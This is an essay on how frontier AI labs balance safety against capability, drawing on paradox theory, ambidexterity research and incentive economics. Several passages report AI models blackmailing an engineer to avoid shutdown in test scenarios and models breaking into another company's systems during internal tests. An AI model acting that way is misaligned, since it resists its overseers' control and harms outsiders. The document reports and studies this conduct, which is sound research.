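# Safety and capability as competing goals inside AI labs: what paradox and ambidexterity research explains

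## The two goals, and how to tell whether a lab holds both

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier lab wants its models to do more, because customers pay for that and rivals are rarely far behind. It also wants to keep those models from causing serious harm. Both goals depend on the same engineers, chips and executives, and they sometimes require opposite decisions.

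Management scholars have studied firms with opposed goals since the 1970s, and two areas of their research apply to AI labs. Paradox theory covers opposed goals that depend on each other. Ambidexterity research covers how firms separate opposed kinds of work and reconnect them. Economists would explain much of the same conduct by incentives and competition alone. To judge between these explanations, an observer must first be able to tell a lab that holds both goals from a lab that holds one and only talks about the other.

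### Capability work and safety work

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can only continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that this model does not follow instructions and that it repeats the misinformation and abuse in its training data. Developers then show the model examples of good responses. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

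Capability work is research and engineering, at any of these stages, meant to make models able to do more. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a clear example from a Chinese lab. Researchers gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, the program scored them, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The researchers did not show the model how to reason. During this training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

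Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to keep models from causing serious harm, and it includes advice to delay or stop. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the field into security (preventing people from stealing or tampering with the models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (ensuring the models do not cause harm of their own accord) and policy.

Anthropic's work on blackmail is an example from alignment. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly when researchers placed them in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded. Researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained a Claude model on responses that resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate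 of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also gave ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%. The best training data was quite different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. It matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The researchers add that their tests cover a limited set of situations, so a score of zero would not rule out harm elsewhere.

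### How the goals conflict, and how they depend on each other

A decision at Anthropic in late 2026 shows most of the conflicts at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief could copy them. The most obvious sacrifice was time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

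Safety and capability work also compete for staff. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, out of the teams that build its models. People who know how to train a frontier model are useful to both goals but can't work full time on both. Both goals also need computing power. Each experiment by Kutasov and colleagues required further training of a Claude model, on chips that could have served customers or helped to build a successor.

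The two goals conflict most sharply over whether to release a model at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) improved, and that some launches slipped. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because the company did not want to start a race. By his account, the delay had real commercial consequences.

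Yet progress on each goal depends on the other. An Anthropic safety researcher wrote in *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, that the company's ability to do safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. The blackmail research supports this claim. Anthropic's older safety training consisted mostly of conversations. It worked well enough while people mainly chatted with models, but failed once models could use software tools and act on their own. Researchers could hardly have studied that failure in models too weak to show it.

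Amodei makes a stronger claim, that a careful company at the front can pull its rivals towards better practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The essay concedes that this pull is strongest from first place, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practice, which is a bad trade if the safer practice is still inadequate. Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's admission that a company can exert some of this pull from second place. That seems right as far as it goes, because safety researchers need models near the frontier, but that doesn't mean their employer must be in first place.

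Capability work also depends on safety work. Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human examples and ratings (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers described the technique as a way of aligning models, and it also made them far more useful. Neglecting safety can also delay capability work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

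This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a lab holds both goals. A company that cared only about capability would still train its models to follow instructions and guard its weights, because stolen weights are a commercial loss. It would act differently from a company with both goals only when safety work requires a sacrifice and brings no commercial return.

### Basic concepts and three outcomes

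In a trade-off, more of one good means less of another, and a best balance can be calculated. Management scholars define a paradox as two demands that contradict each other, depend on each other, and persist over time. Carmine and Smith (2021) write in *Organizational Paradox* that earlier organisation theorists advised managers to resolve competing demands by choosing one option, while paradox theorists hold that some tensions cannot be resolved and that managers have to keep working with them. Whether safety and capability form a paradox in this strict sense is debatable.

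A dual mandate is an organisation's formal duty to pursue two goals that can conflict. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. A company that pursues two goals without a formal duty is free to drop one.

Ambidexterity is an organisation's ability to do two opposed kinds of work at once. As Hill (2023), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, recounts, scholars have largely settled on one pair, exploring new business and exploiting existing business, though early authors applied the idea to other pairs. Applying it to safety and capability is therefore an extension, since both involve a good deal of exploring. Researchers in this tradition describe two main designs:

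- Structural separation gives opposed kinds of work to different units, each with its own staff, goals and culture. Its proponents pair it with leadership integration, which joins the separated units through a senior team that is answerable for both goals.
- Contextual ambidexterity does without separate units. The same people divide their own time between both goals, and managers try to create conditions in which they will.

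A lab with two goals may hold both, so that each sometimes prevails in decisions that matter. It may instead alternate between periods of fast development and periods of caution. Hill notes that most scholars treat this as an alternative to ambidexterity, not a form of it. The two training pauses of summer 2026 fit this pattern, since both followed incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

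The remaining possibility is absorption, in which one goal keeps its name but the organisation pursues it only where it serves the other. Either goal could in principle absorb the other, but in a company with investors and close rivals, safety is more likely to be absorbed because its benefits are harder to see and often fall to people outside the firm. Absorption need not involve hypocrisy, since staff may do excellent alignment research that also improves the product and never notice that nobody funds alignment research without a product benefit.

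The three states can look identical on a given day. A lab in a cautious phase publishes the same announcements as a lab that holds both goals, so the evidence has to cover several years and include some decisions that required real sacrifice.

### Five signs

Reporting lines are the easiest sign to observe but probably the weakest, because they show who may speak to whom but little about whose view prevails. If the head of safety answers to an executive whose success depends only on launches, objections have to pass through someone with a reason to discount them. A direct line to the chief executive or the board is better, provided they are really answerable for both goals.

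A more telling sign is whether anyone has the authority to delay or block a training run or a release against the wishes of those who want it. It is hard to tell whether that authority is real until someone uses it at a significant sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay is ambiguous evidence. Amodei's word "substantial" suggests a large sacrifice, and the company says no incident forced the delay. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rojas also noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on their later training, a question a commenter raised under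 StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

Amodei chose the delay as chief executive, so it is evidence that he is willing to stop, but not that anyone else could make the company stop. OpenAI's new monitoring system comes closer to an independent power to stop work, at least for small decisions. By Nolan's account in September, the system alerts safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and triggers an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

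The share of people and computing power a lab gives to safety matters more than the headcount. Reassigning more than 100 staff is a bigger commitment for a small company than for a large one, and it means more if the moves are permanent. The kind of work matters too. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security from April 2026. Security is safety work by the definition above, but it also protects the company's property, so a lab in which capability had absorbed safety might make the same move. Spending on research that could lead to an unwelcome answer is better evidence that a lab holds both goals.

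What an organisation measures and rewards shapes what its staff do unsupervised. Capability work has an advantage because a score such as DeepSeek's is quick to compute and hard to dispute. Safety teams can set targets too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method of finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method was meant to match the combined efforts of all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding such gaps. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. A public goal with a date has some value, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

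Measuring safety can also mislead a lab. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios like their tests lowered the test score without reducing misconduct on separate audits. A manager who paid staff by that score would have gained very little safety. What earns a bonus or a promotion is the most important part of this sign, but labs publish far less about it than about what they measure.

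The final test is whether the arrangement survives a change of leader. Amodei said that the early decision to hold back Claude set the company's culture, and he may well be right. But he has led Anthropic since its founding, so nobody knows how much of that culture would survive under a successor with other priorities. A rule in a charter, or a veto that belongs to an office rather than a person, is more likely to last. The departure of a strong head of safety tests the same thing on a smaller scale.

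### Why a team's existence or closure proves little

Ambidexterity research gives reasons to doubt that founding a safety team is a commitment and closing one a betrayal, as news coverage of the labs often suggests. Hill reports that the scholars who proposed structural separation stress that separate units are not enough without a senior team that allocates resources to both and connects their work. A safety team can publish good papers for years without the computing power to test the newest model or a say in its release.

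When a lab dissolves a safety team, as OpenAI has done more than once, the change is just as ambiguous, because the work may have spread to the people who build the models or it may have stopped. In a study that Hill summarises, Raisch and Tushman followed new business units that began apart from the rest of their companies and lost that special status when they succeeded and became full business units. Hill also describes a survey of small and medium-sized German firms in which separate structures, a supportive working environment and a versatile chief executive acted largely as substitutes for one another, so a firm that lacks one may get by on another. To find out whether a lab's safety work has spread or stopped, one can check where the team's staff and computing power went, and who, if anyone, can now hold up a release.

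## What paradox theory claims, and whether safety and capability fit it

Paradox theory offers an explanation of how a lab can pursue two goals for years and then lose one without anybody deciding to drop it. Smith and Lewis (2011) gave the theory its standard form in *Toward a Theory of Paradox*, which presents a "dynamic equilibrium model of organizing". The equilibrium is dynamic because managers favour one goal in one decision and the other in the next, rather than settling on a fixed balance. If they do this well, both goals survive.

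### The dynamic equilibrium model

The model starts with latent tensions, which exist before anyone notices them. *Paradox as a Metatheoretical Perspective* (Lewis and Smith, 2014) traces these to the structure of organisations. The parts of an organisation have different tasks, and each can work alone for a time, but the whole succeeds only if the parts fit together. In a frontier lab, one team might train models while another tests them for dangerous behaviour. As long as both teams have enough chips and no release date is near, they may never quarrel.

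Scarcity, plurality and change turn a latent tension into one that people feel. Scarcity means a shortage of money, staff, time or, in a lab, computing power. Plurality means that groups such as customers, investors, regulators and employees make legitimate demands that conflict. Change upsets arrangements that used to work, such as Anthropic's older safety training once its models could use software tools. Lewis and Smith add that people under pressure tend to widen the gap themselves by concentrating on what they understand and control, and by working more closely with colleagues who share their focus.

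What happens next depends on whether people respond defensively and cling to whichever goal suits their own skills and priorities, or accept that the tension will last and look for ways to serve both goals. Lewis and Smith describe a study at Lego, where middle managers had to manage teams that were supposed to manage themselves. In "sparring sessions" with a researcher, the managers treated the contradiction first as a problem to solve, then as a choice between two options, and finally as a paradox they would have to live with. They eventually set goals and direction themselves and left daily difficulties to the teams.

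So organizations that accept the tension still need practical arrangements to manage it. Smith and Lewis recommend combining differentiation, which gives each demand dedicated attention, with integration, which looks for ways the demands can help each other. A lab might give testing its own staff and schedule, then require testers and developers to decide on each release together.

The last step is a cycle. In a virtuous cycle, people who have handled one conflict well become more willing to face the next. In a vicious cycle, a defensive response brings temporary relief but makes the underlying problem worse, so people become more defensive. Lewis and Smith illustrate this with company boards. A board that only collaborates with its executives develops groupthink, and one that only controls them creates distrust. As results get worse, each board does more of what caused the trouble. A lab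 could enter the same cycle if it cut testing to meet a release date, spent weeks repairing the faulty model, fell behind schedule and cut testing again to catch up.

### Six defensive responses

Lewis (2000) named six defences that people use against paradox, using terms from psychoanalysis. According to *Paradox Research in Management Science* (Schad, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), Freud thought that inner tensions cause anxiety and that people find temporary relief through defences such as avoidance and projection. The lab examples below are invented.

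- **Splitting** keeps the two demands apart so that they never meet. A lab gives its safety researchers a separate office and freedom to publish, but never invites them to launch meetings.
- **Projection** assigns the unwelcome side of the conflict to someone else. Executives talk about reckless rivals and do not examine their own testing.
- **Repression** means ignoring the conflict. A manager takes a risk off the agenda because the team discussed it last quarter.
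- **Regression** is a return to a time when nobody felt the tension. Researchers go back to releasing everything quickly, as they did when models were too weak to do much harm.
- **Reaction formation** exaggerates one side to drive out the other. After staff criticise a rushed launch, the leaders praise speed more loudly than before.
- **Ambivalence** is lukewarm commitment to both sides. A lab runs every safety test on its list but never decides which result would delay a release.

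Jarzabkowski, Lê and Van de Ven (2013) point out in *Responding to competing strategic demands* that splitting causes the least open conflict and reaction formation the most. They followed a telecommunications company that wanted to profit from its network while a regulator required the network division to serve competitors on the same terms as the company's own retail divisions. Managers first tried to get around the contradiction, which threatened the company's survival, but later accepted it in how they responded. A lab is in a fairly similar position, since part of it also has to protect outsiders at some cost to sales. But a regulator enforced the second demand at the telecommunications company, whereas a lab does much of its safety work voluntarily and can drop it more easily.

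### Do safety and capability meet the definition?

Smith and Lewis require the opposed elements of a paradox to exist at the same time, and safety and capability certainly do in a frontier lab. The other conditions (contradiction, interdependence and persistence) need more checking.

Contradiction is the easiest to show, because safety and capability work compete for chips, staff and time before release. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom and quotes the concern in OpenAI's charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The same passage suggests that the contradiction comes partly from circumstances, since a delay hurts a lab mainly because its rivals do not wait. For that reason, the paper recommends that labs coordinate on safety research. If coordination removed most of the conflict, competition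 would explain more of it than any inherent opposition between the goals.

Safety and capability are interdependent in some kinds of safety work but not in others. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives examples of capability research that helps safety, such as pretraining, which makes models more accurate, more robust and easier to monitor. The paper also warns that improving a safety score may make the model more capable and so bring other dangers closer. It advises researchers to choose work that improves safety more than ordinary progress would. That advice makes sense only if people can separate the two goals to some extent.

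Paradox theorists disagree about how closely opposed elements must be connected. Schad and colleagues report that some see the elements as distinct but more effective together, while others think neither can exist without the other. Safety and capability fit the first, looser view. Training a model to follow instructions serves both goals at once, but holding back a finished model helps capability work only if it prevents an accident that would have set the lab back further. When the likely victims are outsiders, the accident may never set the lab back. The two goals therefore depend on each other least in the decisions where they conflict most, which is the main weakness in the case for calling them a paradox.

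Schad and colleagues treat persistence as a consequence of contradiction and interdependence, so doubts about interdependence are also doubts about persistence. The conflict has kept returning so far, from Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude to its 2026 delay. But that covers only a few years, and the conflict could still end. For example, researchers might find an alignment method that adds nothing to the cost of training, or governments might make every lab wait for the same tests. Lewis and Smith do not count a conflict as a paradox if the two opposed positions give way to a new synthesis. They call this a dialectic, and some optimists about alignment expect roughly that.

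### The objection that this is an ordinary trade-off

An economist could accept all these facts and still call the problem a trade-off rather than a paradox. Suppose each extra week of testing costs a lab $50 million in lost sales. The next week would prevent expected harm worth $80 million, and each later week would prevent less. The lab should keep testing until an extra week prevents only $50 million of harm, then release the model. The estimates will be rough, and the lab will have to repeat the exercise for its next model, but the problem is still a trade-off. If a lab always releases before that point, its leaders may care more about sales than about harm to other people.

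Many management scholars would agree with much of this. Lewis and Smith contrast their view with contingency theory, whose supporters ask when a manager should favour one demand over another and recommend whatever best fits the situation.

Berti and Cunha (2023) take the objection seriously in *Paradox, Dialectics or Trade-Offs?* They call the concept of paradox "still too fuzzy" and doubt that acceptance and a search for balance are always the best response, partly because such advice can lead people to put up with injustice. They propose adding trade-offs to the theory. A trade-off becomes a paradox when people facing it cannot rationally justify any of the available choices, a condition they call undecidability.

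Berti, Clegg and colleagues (2026) explain the idea more fully in *Paradox enactment*. People at work have to act and give reasons that others will accept, and usually they manage both. A shop assistant who puts a loyal customer first can defend this by pointing out that the owner values loyalty. Undecidability arises when the standards for a good reason contradict one another, as they did for the Volkswagen engineers whose employer demanded a fast, cheap and clean diesel car that existing technology did not allow.

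By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay was a trade-off. Amodei weighed its drawbacks against its benefits and defended the choice in public. The outcome was uncertain, but people often justify decisions under uncertainty. A better candidate for a paradox is the tension in Amodei's "Race to the Top" between staying in front and not speeding up the race. If a lab's leaders treated both as absolute duties, they could not defend any place in the field, because leading would violate the duty not to speed up the race and falling back would violate the duty to stay in front. Amodei avoids this by treating the two as considerations to weigh, which makes the problem a very hard trade-off rather than a paradox.

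Berti and Cunha's reply preserves the concept of paradox, but whether safety and capability form one now depends on the standards a particular person has to meet. The same release might be a trade-off for the chief executive and a paradox for the tester who has to approve it. Undecidability is also hard to observe from outside, because people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done.

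### Contradictory orders and unnoticed tensions

Advice to embrace a paradox is of little use to somebody with no freedom to act on it, as Berti and Simpson (2021) argue in *The Dark Side of Organizational Paradoxes*. They use the term "pragmatic paradoxes" for contradictory demands on people who can neither satisfy them nor discuss them. In one of their examples, taken from the communication theorist Paul Watzlawick, a commander orders an army barber to shave only those soldiers who cannot shave themselves. The barber disobeys the order if he shaves his own face, breaks regulations if he grows a beard, and is guilty of insubordination if he points out the problem.

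Real workplaces produce milder versions, such as an order to report mistakes at once in a company that punishes mistakes. Berti and Simpson found three common reactions in earlier research. Some people become deeply suspicious of their colleagues, some obey every instruction literally and stop thinking for themselves, and some withdraw. Literal obedience would be the most dangerous reaction in a frontier lab. A tester whose manager wants both an honest verdict on a model and approval by Friday could run exactly the tests on the list, find nothing and look no further. Berti and Simpson consider it victim-blaming to tell such a person to develop a better attitude to tension. Their remedy is to give people more authority, including the freedom to question an order.

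Li (2021) objected in *Solving Paradox by Reducing Expectation* that redistributing power is often impractical and that people can always escape a paradox by expecting less, using Google's response to the Chinese government's demand for internet censorship as an example. Berti and Simpson replied in *On the Practicality of Resisting Pragmatic Paradoxes* that Google could survive without the Chinese market, whereas their argument concerns people who can hardly leave. They admitted that they had not said how little freedom a person must have before the argument applies.

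That limit matters for frontier labs, whose technical staff are in great demand. A well-known researcher who receives impossible orders can resign and find another job within weeks, while a contractor, or a junior employee whose visa depends on the job, may have to put up with them. Li's remedy would also ease the conflict in a lab, but if the safety staff expected less, the lab would move a step closer to absorption.

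Power also affects which tensions people notice. Berti and colleagues distinguish between concerns that some people in an organisation hold and concerns that have acquired authority. A concern acquires authority when someone with enough influence gets it into a plan, budget, standard or performance measure. People experience a paradox only when two opposed concerns have both acquired authority. If one side outmanoeuvres the other early, the tension stays latent. Berti and colleagues cite a study of a publishing company in which middle managers began to feel the conflict between print and digital products after their superiors had written digital goals into strategic plans, incentives and deadlines.

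Calm inside a lab is therefore poor evidence that safety and capability are in balance. The safety staff may have won their argument, or they may never have got a safety threshold into the launch criteria. An open quarrel over a release at least shows that people with some standing still defend both goals. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know which concerns people raised and how the lab handled them, and that information is mostly in internal documents and the memories of former staff.

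### Applications to AI

Researchers have begun to apply paradox theory to technology companies. *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025), for example, uses it to examine the experience of blind and low-vision employees. The most ambitious application to AI is *Responsible AI* (2026), in which Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari argue that organisations go wrong when they treat value and responsibility as a trade-off. Their argument is more about companies that deploy AI, such as a bank that uses it for credit decisions, than about the labs that build it.

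The paper includes a formal definition. Let C be a way of deploying AI, V(C) its value to the organisation and R(C) its risk. A paradoxical tension exists under three conditions:

1. Contradiction: some deployment has both higher value and higher risk than another.
2. Interdependence: value and risk vary together.
3. Persistence: no single deployment has both the highest possible value and the lowest possible risk.

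Ordinary trade-offs also meet these conditions. Driving faster saves time but raises the risk of a crash, time and risk both depend on speed, and no speed is best for both. Yet few people would call choosing a driving speed a paradox. The third condition also doesn't refer to time, although Smith and Lewis meant persistence over time.

Jafari and colleagues also offer a proof that trade-off thinking makes tension rise without end. The manager in their model maximises λV − (1 − λ)R, where V is value, R is risk and λ is the weight on value, but conditions change and the manager always reacts too late. They then introduce an equation for the growth of tension in which every term is positive, so they assume what they set out to prove. A manager who accepted the paradox would presumably react late as well. Integration, one of the strategies they recommend instead, requires the organisation to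 maximise value while keeping risk below a fixed limit, which is a standard way to settle a trade-off.

The evidence behind the framework is modest. Jafari and colleagues reviewed 88 studies, and 12 specialists gave the framework average scores between 5.4 and 6.1 out of 7. The research design lists four organisational cases, but the paper gives no results from them. Jafari and colleagues describe the framework as primarily conceptual and call for large-scale tests.

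A search of preprints found no study that tests paradox theory inside a frontier lab. The search did not cover management journals, so such a study may exist. For now, the case for applying the theory to labs rests on its fit with public events and on research in other industries.

### What the theory predicts for labs

Lewis and Smith write that a one-sided or compromising response to the tension "will be fleeting" and that the tension will return, perhaps more strongly. If the theory is right, a lab that neglects safety should have more incidents, internal conflict and forced pauses than its careful rivals, and a lab that neglects capability should lose the models and staff that its safety research needs. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a lab where one goal absorbed the other for many years without the lab having more trouble than its rivals. An economist would expect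 that outcome where the harm falls on people outside the lab.

The theory also implies that conflict will intensify when chips run short, when new groups gain a say in decisions, or when models acquire new abilities. The training pauses of 2026 fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for paradox theory over its rivals, because almost anyone would expect people to argue more when resources are short or something has just gone wrong.

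Comparing labs would be more informative. If paradox theory is right, labs whose leaders regard the conflict as permanent, give each goal its own resources and bring the two sides together for major decisions should do better on both goals over several years than labs whose leaders look for one correct balance. If a lab with a fixed rule, such as never releasing a model above a certain risk score, did just as well on both, the trade-off view would explain the results equally well and more simply. If Berti and Simpson are right, contradictory orders should produce silence and literal obedience among staff who cannot easily leave, and open objections or resignations among those who can.

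Critics can fairly complain that paradox theory, as people often use it, fits any outcome. Researchers can call the tension between safety and capability latent when a lab is quiet and salient when staff quarrel. They can call a compromise part of a dynamic equilibrium if it works and a defence if it fails. A separate safety team can count as splitting, which Jarzabkowski and colleagues list among the defensive responses, or as differentiation, which Smith and Lewis recommend. The difference is supposed to be whether anyone reconnects the separated parts, but a researcher who already knows the outcome will be tempted to choose the label that suits it.

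Paradox theorists are partly aware of the problem. Lewis and Smith call their approach a metatheory, meaning a general perspective that does not depend on particular variables or methods. No single result can refute such a perspective, though one can refute a specific model built from it. Schad and colleagues reviewed 133 articles and found that researchers had studied types of paradox, collective responses and outcomes extensively but dynamics much less. That gap is serious because the theory's firmest predictions concern dynamics, namely its vicious and virtuous cycles.

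In *Methods of Paradox*, Andriopoulos and Gotsi urge researchers to show that a tension is contradictory, interrelated, simultaneous and persistent before calling it a paradox, and to use a reliable procedure for identifying one. For frontier labs, such a procedure would have to classify each response when the lab makes it, for example by recording whether the safety team attends launch decisions and can block them. It would also have to set in advance how many years can count as "fleeting". Without that limit, a theorist could dismiss every stable case of absorption by saying that the tension has not come back yet.

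## Rival explanations from economics: incentives, advocates and competition

An economist who saw a lab neglect safety would probably ask what the lab rewards before asking how its leaders think about the tension between safety and capability. Economic explanations don't require the two goals to form a paradox. They can show why well-meaning staff drop one of two tasks, why an organisation might want people who argue for only one side, and how investors and rivals can weaken a company's good intentions.

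### Pay and the division of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants an employee to do several things but can measure only some of them well. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't cover. Some teachers may also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

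Capability work resembles the basic skills on those tests, because a lab can quickly score a new model on a benchmark. Safety work is more like creative thinking, because nobody can count the accidents that a safety team prevents.

A simplified version of the model shows how far rewards can distort effort. Let e1 be the effort that a lab's staff put into capability and e2 the effort they put into safety. They receive b1 for each unit of capability effort and b2 for each unit of safety effort, in money, promotion or esteem. Effort is also a burden, which equals

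½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2.

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The number k describes how work on one task changes the burden of the other. Staff choose the efforts that make their total reward minus this burden as large as possible, so they add effort to each task until the reward for one more unit equals the extra burden:

b1 = e1 + k·e2 and b2 = e2 + k·e1.

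Replacing e1 in the second equation with b1 − k·e2 gives

e2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²),

and the same steps give e1 = (b1 − k·b2) / (1 − k²). These formulas hold for k between −1 and 1. Effort can't be negative, so staff do no safety work at all once b2 ≤ k·b1, even though the lab still rewards it.

Suppose that capability earns a reward of 1 and safety a reward of 0.5. The results depend heavily on k:

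| | Capability effort | Safety effort | Safety effort if b1 falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| k = 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| k = −0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When k is 0.5, safety work stops, and the lab can revive it by paying less for capability, but the same pay cut reduces safety work when k is −0.5. Two managers who disagree about the sign of k will therefore recommend opposite policies, even if they care equally about safety.

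### What k means in a lab

A positive k means that the tasks compete for the same person's time and energy. An engineer who has spent the week fixing a training run has little of either left for designing a safety test. A negative k means that doing one task makes the other easier. The engineer who trained the model may know where it is likely to fail and already have the tools to check.

Both descriptions are plausible, and k probably differs between kinds of safety work. Alignment training uses much the same skills and software as capability training, which suggests a low or negative k. Arguing for a delay uses neither, and it may strain relations with colleagues. The sign of k could change during a project, from negative in the early months to positive in the last weeks before a release, when time is short.

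Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best way to reward an employee with several tasks depends on whether effort on one task makes effort on the others easier or harder for that employee. Whether the tasks support each other in the finished product does not affect the best rewards in the same way. Much of the public argument about whether safety and capability support each other is about the product, so it doesn't settle how labs should reward their staff. OpenAI's work on GPT-3, for example, served both goals at once, but a manager can't infer from this whether a tired engineer will run one more safety test.

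In most of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that attention is fully interchangeable between tasks (k = 1). Staff then give all their effort to whichever task pays better, however small the difference.

### How an employer can respond

A lab can reward safety more only if it has a way to measure it. When part of a job is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom often recommend weaker rewards for the part that is easy to measure. They note that homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although the date is easy to check. A builder who hurried for the bonus might neglect courtesy and attention to detail. If the unmeasured part of a job is vital, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without extra pay.

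To see the size of the effect in the worked example, suppose k is 0.5, the lab can't measure safety effort, and the 0.5 its staff gain from safety work comes only from their concern about harm. A unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the lab. Ignoring the risk staff bear when their pay varies, the paper's formula gives a best reward for capability of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, half of what the work is worth. Staff then put 0.33 units of effort into each task.

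Now suppose that the lab values a unit of safety effort at only 0.2, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm. The best reward for capability rises to 0.9, and safety effort falls to about 0.07, even though the staff care about safety as much as before. A lab can therefore come close to absorption without hypocrisy or any defensive reaction to anxiety.

Employers can also restrict the competing task. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard rigid bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. A lab could forbid any release until certain tests are complete, which would remove the gain from skipping them.

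Their analysis of job design favours something close to structural separation, with one worker given the tasks that are hardest to measure and another given the easiest. The employer can then reward measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. Ambidexterity scholars recommend separate units partly so that each can have its own culture, but in this analysis the whole benefit comes from separate rewards. A safety team whose members earn the same launch bonus as everyone else would therefore gain little from being a separate unit.

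Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide work. On a production line, for example, the same person controls both speed and quality. Much alignment work is similar, because the people who train a model also shape its behaviour.

Anderson and Schmittlein, whom Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, studied why some electronics firms employ their own salespeople and others use independent agents. The best predictor was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Where measurement was difficult, firms tended to use employees, whom they could pay weaker commissions and keep from selling other companies' products. This supports the model's general logic but doesn't establish the size or sign of k in a lab.

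### Why one-sided investigators can find more

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason to assign opposed tasks to different people. Courts have a separate lawyer for each side, and governments have separate ministers for industry and the environment. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that an organisation often finds it easier to verify what it decided than how well someone investigated, so it rewards investigators according to the decision. Evidence for one side then cancels evidence for the other, so a person who finds both looks no more useful than a person who finds nothing.

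A hypothetical lab plans a limited release of a model. Evidence that the model is safe would justify a wider release, and evidence of danger would justify a delay. If both kinds of evidence turn up, or neither does, the lab keeps its plan. Looking for each kind takes one unit of effort and succeeds 60% of the time.

A single investigator who is rewarded only for changing the plan has a 60% chance of earning the reward by looking for one kind of evidence. Looking for both kinds lowers the chance to 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because the findings sometimes cancel out. A bigger reward therefore won't encourage the investigator to look for both. A reward for keeping the plan won't either, because the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

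The lab can solve this problem by using two advocates. Each wins when they find evidence and the other does not, which happens 24% of the time. A reward of about 4.2 units for winning covers each advocate's effort, so the lab gets both investigations. If evidence is rarer, the lab can persuade one person to look for both kinds, but it has to pay more. When each search has a 30% chance of success, one investigator must be paid at least 3.5 units on average for work that two advocates would do for 2.

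For a frontier lab, this means that the head of safety can concentrate on finding the best case for caution, while someone else finds the best case for release and a third person decides. But the person deciding has to be fairly impartial. If the chief executive acts on evidence of danger only one time in ten, the reward for finding it must be ten times as large, or the safety team will stop looking. A safety team with no influence over releases will therefore lose arguments and eventually have less evidence to support them.

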